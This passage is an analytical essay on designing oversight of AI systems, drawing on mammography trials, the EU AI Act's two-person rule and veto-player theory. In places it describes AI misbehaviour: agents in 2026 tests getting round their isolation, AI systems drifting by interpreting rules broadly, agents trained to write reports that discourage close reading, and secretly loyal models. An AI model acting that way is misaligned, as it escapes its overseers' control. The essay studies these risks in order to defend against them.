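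With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. Interval cancers, the closest equivalent in screening to a false pass, occurred at 0.88 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was just within that limit. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

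Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and a two-year follow-up can't distinguish the harmful cancers from the harmless ones.

MASAI is strong evidence that a second human reader isn't always worth keeping, but it doesn't support removing redundancy altogether. The hospitals replaced a second radiologist with a different kind of reader, software that examined every image. They still had two radiologists read the images the software scored as highest risk, and at least one read every other image, so a person could still find a cancer the software had scored low. A ministry that let AI approve low-risk contracts without human review would have no such protection, and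 a forgery good enough to fool the AI would tend to be rated low-risk.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, may be a stronger challenge to the case for human review. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist working with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both arrangements met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The last human reader may therefore add fairly little to average detection.

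Averages are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a type of failure never occurs among 53,000 women, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 18,000. A faulty software update could also lower the scores at every hospital that installs it, whereas tired radiologists miss cancers one woman at a time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version MASAI used with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. That is an improvement, but it means an update can change which women get a second radiologist even if the hospital keeps the same rules.

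Hospitals can discover that something has gone wrong by counting interval cancers two years later. A ministry may never learn which of its approved contracts were corrupt, so it has more reason to keep a person reading some of the files from scratch.

### What overseeing AI does to people

The radiologists in MASAI had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI, and the trial was too short to show whether they or their successors would keep that skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, yet they have to take over in the cases the machines can't handle.

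In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, to get worse among people who supervise AI agents as the agents repeatedly ask for approval. People also tend to lean towards an agent's answer if they see it before forming their own view. According to research reviewed in the paper, even experienced programmers who oversee coding agents treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

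Spatola reports experiments that support the same conclusion. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

Better AI could make the problem worse. If a reviewer reads 20 contracts a day and one in 1,000 is bad, they will see a bad one about every ten working weeks. If the agents improve until only one in 10,000 is bad, the reviewer will see one about every two years, and most people would find it hard to stay alert for that long.

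Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve any report that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could push agents towards writing reports that discourage close reading. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it.

Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence it reviews varies in relevance. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from approving contracts. Some of the evidence about agents comes from programmers' own accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. That difference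 makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. In MASAI, radiologists who saw the software's marks did better overall, which also counts against the most pessimistic view, although the published results don't show how often they made a mistake by following the software.

The remedies they propose would all restore something a reviewer needs:

- **Judging first:** reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation.
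- **Planted errors:** managers insert known mistakes and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.
- **Unaided practice:** staff regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Separate roles:** the reviewer gains nothing from approval and has no output target that rewards it.

Mitchell and colleagues want institutions to combine measures like these, but no one has yet tested the whole package. Having reviewers judge first takes as long as doing the work, so a ministry couldn't do it for a million contracts. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on each file, but this is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it may leave files open for longer.

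About 20 officials could fully review a tenth of a ministry's contracts. The ministry might send them the contracts that the AI rates as riskiest, as MASAI did, plus a random sample of the rest. The random files would keep the officials in practice and might reveal forgeries that the AI had rated as safe. Planted forgeries would serve the same purpose as in the tests of AI reviewers, and would give the officials something to find more often than once every two years.

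### Two people for every face match

European law requires a human double check in one case, remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organization may not act on a match from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule covers systems such as cameras that pick people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database, but not one-to-one checks, as when a gate compares a traveller's face with their passport.

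The two-person rule has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are probably among the main users of this technology, so how often the rule applies in practice will depend heavily on how many governments use the exception.

The two-person rule in Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, left the article's wording alone but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, so the rule applies from December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

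The law requires skill and authority but is much less definite about time and information. The EU AI Act's *Recital 73*, which explains the rule, allows one of the two people to be the system's own operator. It also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough. A log can show that two people pressed a button, but not that the second person checked before learning what the first had decided. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the hospital research, similarly notes that a documented check was not necessarily independent.

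Face matching is also a hard case for a second opinion. The software searches a large database for the most similar face, so its false matches will tend to look like the person being sought. Both reviewers see the same misleading pair of photographs, so they may well make the same mistake. A reviewer who also knew that the suspect was in another city that day could do much better, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check.

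Regulators haven't settled how to test whether such oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well overseers perform. A log showing that two people confirmed a match would satisfy a checklist. An agency could run a cheaper version of the experiment by planting known false matches and checking whether reviewers catch them.

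## How veto players make policy stable, including bad policy

The two people who confirm a face match are both supposed to want a correct identification, so if they disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake. Officials who can block a new law or procedure often disagree because they want different things. The political scientist George Tsebelis has worked out how such differences affect what an institution can change.

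### Three players on a line

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, the rule or policy already in force. In Greece, a new law needs only the parliament's agreement. In the United States, it needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the president. The winset is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and if it is empty, the status quo cannot change.

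Suppose a government has to decide how much of its purchasing to hand to AI, on a scale from 0 (clerks decide every contract) to 10 (AI decides every contract). The audit office wants a 2, the treasury wants a 5, and the digital agency wants a 9. Each prefers whichever option is closer to its own position, and all three must agree to any change.

| Current level | Audit office (2) accepts | Treasury (5) accepts | Digital agency (9) accepts | All three accept |
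|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 10 | Nothing |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |

If the level is now 4, it stays there, because the audit office will accept only a cut and the other two only an increase. The same goes for every level from 2 to 9. At 1, all three want an increase, but the audit office likes 3 no better than 1, since both are one step from its own position, so the new level must be between 1 and 3. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), an earlier article by Tsebelis, quotes a party leader in a Danish coalition on this power to block change: "We could stop everything we did not like."

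Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. If the clerks' union, which wants 0, also gets a veto, a level of 1 can't change, because the union rejects every increase and the others reject every cut. The winset also depends on how far apart the players' preferences are. If the original three wanted 4, 5 and 6, they could move from 1 to anywhere between 1 and 7.

The European Union greatly reduced its number of veto players in 1987. Until then, its member governments had in practice decided unanimously, so each had a veto. The Single European Act let them pass many laws by a large majority instead. According to Tsebelis, they then passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years.

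Many veto players are groups that vote, and their cohesion, or how closely their members agree, can make policy either more or less stable. When a group decides several issues at once by simple majority, members who disagree can form many different majorities, some of which may accept a small change that a united group would refuse. Tsebelis uses this to explain how Congress could make small changes to health care after President Clinton's ambitious plan had failed.

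When a group needs more than a simple majority to change a policy, wider disagreement among its members makes change harder. For example, a five-member committee might need four votes to change a spending level. If its members want levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, they can't change a level that is already anywhere between 4 and 6. If they want 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, they can't change one anywhere between 3 and 7.

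### Reviewers who count as one

Suppose the government's legal department, which wants a 6, also gets a veto. This has no effect, because the legal department would accept any change that both the treasury at 5 and the digital agency at 9 would accept. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a new veto player whose position lies between those of the existing ones doesn't affect which changes are possible.

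The French president's veto over government ordinances can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on who holds the parliamentary majority. Ordinances are a faster alternative to ordinary laws, and they need the president's signature. When the president and the majority belong to the same camp, the president's veto adds no constraint beyond the majority's own. In 1986 the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president couldn't veto.

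By the same rule, three AI reviewers that developers have trained to the same preferences count as one veto player, even if each must approve a change separately. This problem is distinct from the similarity that researchers have measured in AI models' mistakes. Two reviewers with identical preferences may still catch some of each other's mistakes, but they will not disagree about what a change should achieve.

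To add an effective veto player, an institution has to give a reviewer a different aim from the other reviewers. In the hospital-bed purchase, one agent might judge price and delivery, while another judges only whether the losing bidders had a fair chance. More varied aims mean more deadlock, so adding one makes most sense where a bad change would do much more harm than no change.

Absent reviewers can make a rule stricter than it looks. Some amendments in the European Parliament need votes from more than half of all members, not only of those present. If a third of the members are away, such an amendment needs about three-quarters of those present. An AI panel that counts a missing answer as a refusal has the same problem, so an outage at one supplier could block changes that no reviewer opposes.

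### Who writes the proposal

The winset shows which changes are possible, but whoever writes the proposal can choose among them. Tsebelis calls this agenda control. When the current level is 1, the three players will accept anything between 1 and 3. If the audit office drafts the proposal, it can get the 2 it wants. If the digital agency drafts it, it can propose just under 3, and the audit office will accept because the only alternative is staying at 1.

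Tsebelis concludes that Congress usually has more influence over American laws than the president, because Congress writes the bills and the president can only accept or veto them. In parliamentary systems the government usually writes the bills, which gives it the advantage over parliament.

A drafter has more choice when the reviewers agree. If the three players wanted 4, 5 and 6, a drafter who wanted 10 could get nearly 7, and one who wanted 2 could get 2. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher, 2010) found a similar pattern in labour-market reforms in 20 rich countries between 1973 and 2000. Ministers' party politics shaped the reforms only where the veto players wanted fairly similar policies.

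This would matter a great deal in a government that used one AI system to draft its rules and copies of the same system to review them. The drafter would have a wide choice of proposals, and the reviewers would count as only one veto player. A steady bias from the drafter's training or instructions, perhaps towards options that need less human work, could move policy a long way without any plan by the drafter, even if every proposal improved on the previous rule. An institution could test whether AI drafts have such a bias by giving the same problem to systems from several developers and comparing the drafts.

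Reviewers can also hold out for more than a slight improvement. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that opposition parties often do this because voters tend to credit the government for a compromise. Ganghof describes their stubbornness with a "sacrifice ratio," the greatest distance a player will accept between its own position and the new policy, divided by the distance between its position and the current policy. Tsebelis's players have a ratio of 1, so they accept any improvement.

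If the audit office had a ratio of 0.6, it would reject any move from 1 that took the level above 2.6, so the digital agency could no longer get close to 3. But if all three players had a ratio of 0.6, no new level would satisfy them all and the government would be stuck at 1. An institution could instruct AI reviewers to be this demanding, but it should probably do so with only one or two of them.

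### What a veto protects

A veto over individual contracts can have the opposite effect from a veto over changes to the AI system that awards them. An official who refuses to sign a contract stops the AI from making that purchase, but an official who refuses to approve a change to the system leaves it awarding contracts as before.

Suppose AI handles purchasing at level 4, and the digital agency starts a pilot that needs nobody's approval. The pilot grows until AI is in effect working at level 8. The audit office and the treasury want to return to level 4, but the digital agency vetoes any cut. The audit office could have vetoed a formal move from 4 to 8, but its veto can't reverse the move once it has happened. If an institution can expand AI's role without anyone's approval but needs every veto player's consent to reduce it, its vetoes entrench the AI.

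The same thing can happen without a pilot, because any system that applies rules must also interpret them. Tsebelis argues that courts and officials have more freedom to interpret laws when lawmakers are too divided to overrule them. The European Court of Justice made its most important rulings while member governments still had to decide unanimously. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett later found that the court became less active after the governments began deciding by large majorities.

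An AI purchasing system might gradually interpret "urgent purchase" more broadly, so that fewer contracts go to a clerk. If this moves the effective level from 4 to 6, the digital agency will prefer the new reading and refuse to correct it. If overseers can act only together, the system can therefore drift anywhere between 2 and 9 without being corrected. They would have more control if any one of them could dispute a reading and restore the old rule until all three agreed on a new one.

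Tsebelis takes no general view on whether stability is good, since people who like the status quo will usually like the vetoes that protect it. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep whatever pattern of deficits they already had, which was bad for heavily indebted Italy but good for Switzerland. In a study of 87 countries, Daniel Treisman similarly found that federal systems, which have many veto players, tended to lock in low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones.

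An institution that adds vetoes before testing an AI system and correcting its main faults may find those faults very hard to remove.

### Authority that lapses unless renewed

An institution can weaken this protection by changing what happens when its veto players disagree. Suppose the AI's authority to award contracts expires every year, and clerks take over completely unless all three players agree on a renewal. Each player still has a veto and wants the same things as before, but failure to agree now leads to 0 instead of 8. The digital agency can no longer keep the level at 8, because the audit office would rather have 0 than anything above 4, so the three players can agree only on a level between 0 and 4.

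A lapse rule also changes which mistakes are likely. Suppose the AI system develops a serious fault, and each of three overseers independently has a 60% chance of noticing it. If all three have to agree to stop the system, they will do so about 22% of the time. If the system's authority lapses unless all three renew it, the faulty system will lose its authority about 94% of the time.

The drawback is that good systems lapse too. If each overseer wrongly refuses to renew a good system 5% of the time, the system will lapse at about 14% of its renewals. Over five annual renewals, it has about a 54% chance of lapsing at least once.

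Letting any one overseer stop the system at any time would catch as many faults as a lapse rule, provided the overseers kept looking. Under a lapse rule, though, the system's authority ends even if everyone forgets about it. Busy overseers may still renew that authority without reading anything, much as nurses can sign for a double check they haven't really done.

Renewals also give people leverage over unrelated matters. In 2013 Republicans in the US Congress couldn't repeal or defund the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-insurance law, because they controlled only one house. They blocked government funding instead, as The Independent's *US debt* describes. Much of the federal government closed for sixteen days, and the law survived. Tsebelis describes the opposite arrangement, in which last year's budget carries over if lawmakers can't agree on a new one, which prevents a shutdown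 but protects old spending.

A threat to let an AI system lapse is credible only if the institution can manage without it. If the ministry has no procurement clerks left, its overseers may renew the system whatever they think of it. One answer is a milder fallback, in which the AI keeps buying routine supplies and clerks take back the large contracts. But whoever chooses the fallback has a lot of power, because if it is 5 instead of 0, the three players can't agree on anything else and so they get 5.

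### How well the theory fits real governments

Tsebelis tested the theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using 75 significant labour laws that Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer such laws, as the theory predicts, but the effect was small. The most divided government passed only about one law fewer than a single-party government would have.

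Ganghof points out that even this result depends heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them were in office for a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws. Without the four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

Ganghof also doubts that tests like this could ever prove the theory wrong. Researchers must first decide who counts as a veto player. Tsebelis counts every party in a governing coalition, even one whose votes the others don't need, but usually leaves out opposition parties, even when a minority government needs their votes. A researcher who is free to change these choices after seeing the result can make almost any outcome fit the theory.

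Researchers also have to know what each veto player wants. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' ratings of parties on a left-right scale, which are a poor guide to what a party thinks of a particular labour law. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, people would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory.

Players can also share a goal and still want different policies. German politicians and constitutional judges both favour taxing different kinds of income equally. But politicians also have to balance budgets and win elections, so they often write unequal tax laws, which the court can strike down. Two AI reviewers with the same stated goal might likewise block different proposals if one also has to stay within a budget. So an institution can't tell whether one reviewer absorbs another just by comparing the goals in their instructions.

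*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) is a much larger test, covering about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries over roughly twenty years. Its results were mixed. Across all governments, the distance between coalition parties made no clear difference to the number of reforms.

Distance between parties did matter in coalitions where every party's votes were necessary for a majority. Each extra point on the researchers' scale was associated with about 1.7 fewer reforms a year in these coalitions, compared with an average of nearly 18 for all governments. Recessions had a larger effect, adding about three or four reforms a year. The theory seems to work best when each player can actually stop a change. A reviewer whose objections managers routinely override is probably not a veto player, even if the rules grant the reviewer a veto.

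AI reviewers may be easier to study than political parties. A ministry could send a reviewer several thousand invented proposals and record which ones it accepts. From the results, the ministry could estimate the reviewer's policy position and determine whether another reviewer absorbs it. As with the planted forgery tests, the ministry would need to repeat this test whenever the model or its instructions changed.

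### Too few vetoes and too many

MacIntyre (2001) argues in *Institutions and Investors* that both too few and too many veto players put investors at risk. A ruler who can change policy alone can also break promises alone, so investors face sudden reversals. When there are too many veto players, the government can't respond to trouble. MacIntyre therefore expects the risk to investors to follow a U shape, lowest somewhere in the middle.

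The evidence comes from four countries in the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998:

| Country | Veto players, by MacIntyre's count | Main policy problem | Fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | One, the president | Sudden reversals | Extreme |
| Malaysia | One, the ruling coalition | Sudden reversals | Severe |
| Philippines | Three | Neither extreme | Least severe |
| Thailand | At least six | Too slow to act | Severe |

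Thailand's finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, got some spending cuts through the cabinet early in 1997. As the economy got worse, he asked for more, but the coalition parties resisted because the cuts threatened road and building projects they valued. The government also failed to deal with the country's weak finance companies before the currency collapsed in July.

MacIntyre admits that with so few cases "nothing can be strongly demonstrated." Counting veto players also involves some judgement. Malaysia's ruling coalition had more than a dozen parties, but MacIntyre treats it as one player because a single party dominated the rest. Thailand's parties had few ideological differences, so Tsebelis's absorption rule might seem to reduce them to one or two players. MacIntyre counts them separately because they were competing for public money, and each had a reason to hold out for its share. Both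 decisions are reasonable, but the result can depend heavily on how the players are counted.

The argument for having more than one veto player carries over fairly well to AI. If one official can rewrite the instructions of every AI purchasing agent in an afternoon, suppliers can't rely on the rules they bid under. If a second person could veto changes to the instructions, suppliers would have more reason to trust the rules. The Asian cases don't show that three is the right number of veto players, though.

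The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks the United States has become a "vetocracy," a term he uses in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013). The founders designed checks and balances to prevent an overly strong executive, but now that the parties are so polarized, too many people and groups can block a change in policy. Fukuyama doubted that the country would strengthen its ways of making collective decisions without a crisis. Later articles in The American Interest blamed vetoes for slow infrastructure building but also credited checks and balances with restraining some of President Trump's worst instincts.

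The best-known extreme case is Poland's liberum veto. From the seventeenth century, any deputy in the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, the Sejm, could end its session and cancel everything it had passed. Historians usually date the first use to 1652, when Władysław Siciński refused to let the session run past its six-week limit. The session's work ended unless everyone agreed to continue, which is the harshest form of a lapse rule. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

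Poland's neighbours benefited from the liberum veto because Poland couldn't pay for a large army if its deputies couldn't agree on taxes. They paid deputies to use the veto, and Russia guaranteed it in a treaty of 1768. Wars and the power of a few great landowners also contributed much to Poland's decline.

A Sejm that met as a "confederation" could decide by majority, and reformers used one to abolish the liberum veto in 1791. By then, Poland had lost territory to Russia, Prussia and Austria, and in 1795 they divided up what was left.

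## Whether more vetoes make capture harder or easier

Capture occurs when an interest gains control of a decision-maker that is supposed to judge it impartially. Extra vetoes make it harder for that interest to push something through but easier for it to stop something. Poland's neighbours, for example, could once end a session of the Sejm by paying one deputy, but they would have needed every deputy's consent to pass a law.

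### The price of passing and the price of blocking

Suppose five officials must all approve a measure, and a company can buy any of them for 20. If the measure is worth 60 to the company, buying all five costs 100, so the company won't do it. If a measure would instead cost the company 60, it can pay one official 20 to block it and come out 40 ahead.

Some officials may refuse any bribe. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, all five are corrupt one time in 100,000, but at least one is corrupt 41% of the time. A fixed price of 20 probably also understates how much more it costs to buy approval than to buy a veto. Officials who know that the company needs all five can each hold out for more, while officials who know that any one of them can block a measure may undercut one another.

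By counting votes, an institution can change how hard it is to capture. The table is based on the assumption that all the officials would vote against the company unless it paid them.

| Approvals needed from five officials | Cost of passing a measure | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 |

The two costs always add up to 120, so changing the threshold strengthens protection on one side only by weakening it on the other. With seven officials, they add up to 160. Requiring four of the seven to approve sets both costs at 80, which is more than it is worth paying for a measure worth 60.

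A company can also use blocking to win something for itself. Suppose it has made the third-best bid for the hospital beds. It can't afford to bribe all five officials, but it can pay one of them 20 per bid to reject the two better ones. If its own bid is acceptable, the honest officials then approve it, and the company has spent 40 on a contract worth 60.

Veto holders sometimes block a measure without being bribed, because it threatens them directly. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) describes a 2004 Indonesian law that empowered a commission to supervise judges' conduct. Judges resisted, and in 2006 a Constitutional Court case weakened the commission's powers.

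### Bidding against an opponent

The company's cost of capturing the institution changes if a rival bids against it. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two lobbies competing for a legislature's votes. The lobby that wants change makes its offers first, and the lobby that prefers the status quo then gets a last chance to buy votes back. The paper shows that the first lobby can often save money by buying more votes than it needs to win.

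Suppose seven legislators who don't care about a bill decide it by majority vote, and the opposing lobby will spend up to 60 to stop it.

| Votes the first lobby buys | Votes the opponent must win back | Payment per legislator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 240 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 120 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 105 |

If the first lobby buys only four votes, the opponent can break the majority by winning back any one of them, so the lobby has to pay the full 60 that the opponent could spend for each vote. If it buys all seven, the opponent has to win back four, so paying 15 for each is enough.

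If each of the seven legislators had a veto, the opponent would again need only one of them, and the first lobby would have to pay 420. If the bill needed a majority in each of two seven-member chambers, the opponent could block it in either, so the first lobby would have to pay 210 to secure both. A president with a veto would add 60.

In *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, Diermeier and Myerson (1999) model chambers that choose their internal rules to maximize the total payments to their members. They found that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to create more internal veto players or supermajority rules. In the model, chambers add these vetoes because doing so increases their members' payments, whether or not the vetoes protect the public.

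All these calculations assume that the lobbies know what every legislator wants, can see how each one votes, and keep their promises. The results depend even more on the order of the offers. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) discusses an alternative model by Dekel and colleagues in which the lobbies take turns raising their offers. Under majority rule with indifferent legislators and fixed budgets, the lobby with the larger budget wins. The first lobby would then need a budget only slightly above 60, instead of 105.

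Critics have also questioned the assumption that one lobby moves first. In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) had people play the two lobbies while a computer cast the legislators' votes. Players bought supermajorities and mostly responded to changes in the stakes as the theory predicts, but the theory was poor at predicting the exact number and size of the bribes. When both lobbies moved at once, most of these patterns held, but the predictions became less accurate.

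For public contracts, the assumption that a well-funded opponent exists is more doubtful. A padded contract may cost taxpayers far more than 60 in total, but no single taxpayer loses enough to bid against it, so the price of passing it falls back to whatever the officials ask. An opponent also needs time to react. Testa warns in *Bicameralism* that a second chamber can give pressure groups an opportunity when members have no time to consider a request's effects.

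### Dividing what each regulator knows

An institution can also divide information among several officials, so that a corrupt one has less to sell. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators can protect against capture even if all of them are self-interested.

In a simplified example, an inspector finds that a contractor has overcharged. The inspector's silence is worth 60 to a contractor with low costs, but only 20 to one with high costs. An inspector who also sees the contractor's cost records can ask a low-cost contractor for nearly 60. If a different inspector holds those records, the first can be sure of a deal only by asking for 20 or less. The government can then keep the first inspector honest with a reward of just over 20.

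The result depends on regulators making what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. A bolder inspector might ask for 60 and accept that high-cost contractors will refuse. The division would also fail if the inspectors shared information, which two AI agents with access to the same files could easily do.

### Vetoes and economic reform

The best-known evidence that vetoes can weaken special interests comes from the countries that left communism after 1989. In *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) argue that more veto players can encourage reform when special interests want an inefficient version of it.

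A trader who can buy oil at a controlled price and sell it abroad at the market price, for example, wants a half-finished reform, but every veto player has to accept that reform before it can take effect. The trader may be able to afford to buy one president's support, but not that of a parliament and a coalition partner as well. Once the half-finished reform is in force, though, the trader needs only one veto to keep it. Hellman's *Winners Take All* describes early winners in postcommunist countries who blocked later reforms that threatened their gains.

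*The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, an earlier draft by Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), gives data for 24 countries and measures reform on an index from 0 (state socialism) to 100. Near the bottom of the index, a one-standard-deviation increase in veto players was associated with about two extra points of change a year, roughly half the average annual change. The effect shrank as reform advanced and turned negative between 43 and 51. It stayed positive until about 83 for the sale of small shops and services, which few people opposed, but only until about 40 for the restructuring of large enterprises.

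This is weak evidence about special interests, because the draft explains the same pattern without them. It argues that a new veto player may also gain the right to write proposals. On the earlier scale of AI purchasing, a treasury that wants a 5 and decides alone would move the level from 0 to 5. If the digital agency, which wants a 9, gets a veto and writes the proposal, it can propose 9, and the treasury will agree because 9 is closer to 5 than 0 is. The data also record only the size of each year's change, not its direction.

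Other studies disagree about the later stages of reform. Gehlbach and Malesky cite work linking dispersed power to freer trade and stronger rule of law. They also cite a 2007 study by Conor O'Dwyer and Branislav Kovalčík, which found that later reforms such as flat taxes were more likely where there were few veto players.

Djankov and colleagues have much broader data, covering 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. In rich countries, technological reforms, such as letting firms file taxes online under existing law, succeeded 95% of the time. Reforms that needed a new law, and so had to pass more veto points, succeeded 80% of the time. Governments' own proposals to make it easier to start a business succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 39% of their proposals on contract enforcement, where courts can resist.

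Rich countries also attempted more reforms than poor ones and completed a larger share. Djankov and colleagues suggest that rich countries may be better at compensating people who lose from a reform, though they can't separate this from other things that make reform easier. If they are right, an institution that compensates such people gives them less reason to buy a veto. But some failed reforms probably deserved to fail, so the success rate is a poor measure of capture.

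### Two officials and one bribe

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to handle a decision. Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) tested it on 192 people in Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

One player acted as a company and another as an official. The company could send the official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the money, or keep it and then decide whether to do the company a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the company and cost the official 4, but took 24 from other participants or a charity. The same players met for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned corruption.

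In half the sessions, two officials decided together, and either could veto the favour. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they then failed to agree, the company got nothing.

| Who decided | Share of corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% |
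| Two officials, splitting the bribe and the cost | 42% |

If the two officials had each agreed independently 25% of the time, only about 6% of deals would have gone through. They initially disagreed about the favour in roughly a third of cases, but 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal when each official received the full bribe, and 53% did when they split it. Most of the messages were about how to keep the bribes coming, and only about one in eight mentioned the harm to others.

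An official could oppose the favour for selfish reasons, because keeping the money and doing nothing saved 4 units in that round. But the company might then stop paying, and a second official could correct the first one's short-sightedness by pointing this out. Landau expected redundancy to make organizations more reliable, but here it made officials more reliable in carrying out corrupt deals.

The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, who earned pocket money and had no way to report a colleague. A briber has to worry that a real second signatory will go to the police. Horten's student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018), reports a similar experiment. It found no significant effect from letting the two officials communicate, which casts some doubt on persuasion as the explanation. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*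 lists the principle among six examples of anti-corruption practice that can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. The evidence is too limited to justify abolishing second signatures, but a second signatory who shares in the bribes is not much of a safeguard.

### Five AI reviewers and one supplier

An AI reviewer has no use for a bribe, so an outsider has to influence whoever trains, updates or instructs it. If one company supplies all five reviewers, the outsider can corrupt that company instead of paying five separate bribes. If corrupting the company costs 20, the same as one of those bribes, passing a measure that needs all five approvals would cost 20 instead of 100, and blocking one would still cost 20.

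A supplier would probably cost far more to corrupt than a clerk, but the outsider might have to do it only once. Suppose it costs 2,000. The outsider would lose money on a single measure worth 60 but would recover the bribe after 34 such measures, and the ministry awards a million contracts a year. Bribing five human officials would never have paid, because they would have asked for 100 in total for each measure.

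An employee who can send out an update might do the same thing as a bidder with cash, and so might an owner with political ambitions or a government with legal power over the supplier. In an extreme case, the models could be secretly loyal to one person. Bidders can also try to sway the reviewers through the wording of a bid, and wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the other four.

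Dependence on one supplier is most dangerous when a decision concerns that supplier. If the ministry wants to switch to a competitor, the current supplier's reviewers might have to approve the change, which puts the supplier in much the same position as Indonesia's judges. People or another company's systems should decide those cases.

AI reviewers have an advantage over Schikora's officials. The ministry can treat each reviewer's first vote as final and keep reviewers from seeing each other's votes, which removes the stage at which opponents of a corrupt deal gave way. It can also assign reviewers to contracts at random, so that no bidder deals with the same ones for ten rounds. But the reviewers have to stay isolated, and the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests found a way around their isolation.

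### Making vetoes harder to buy

With five separate suppliers, passing a bad measure costs 100 again. But if each supplier's reviewer has a veto, an outsider can still block a good measure for 20, and any of the five companies can block one for free. Voting among seven separate suppliers would protect against both problems, but a government may struggle to find seven with no common owner or underlying model. It could fill the remaining places with human reviewers.

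Using separate suppliers helps only if nobody else controls all the reviewers. An official who writes the instructions for all five is as good a target for capture as a single supplier. The ministry should also decide when updates take effect and apply them to one reviewer at a time, so that a corrupted update can't change every vote on the same day.

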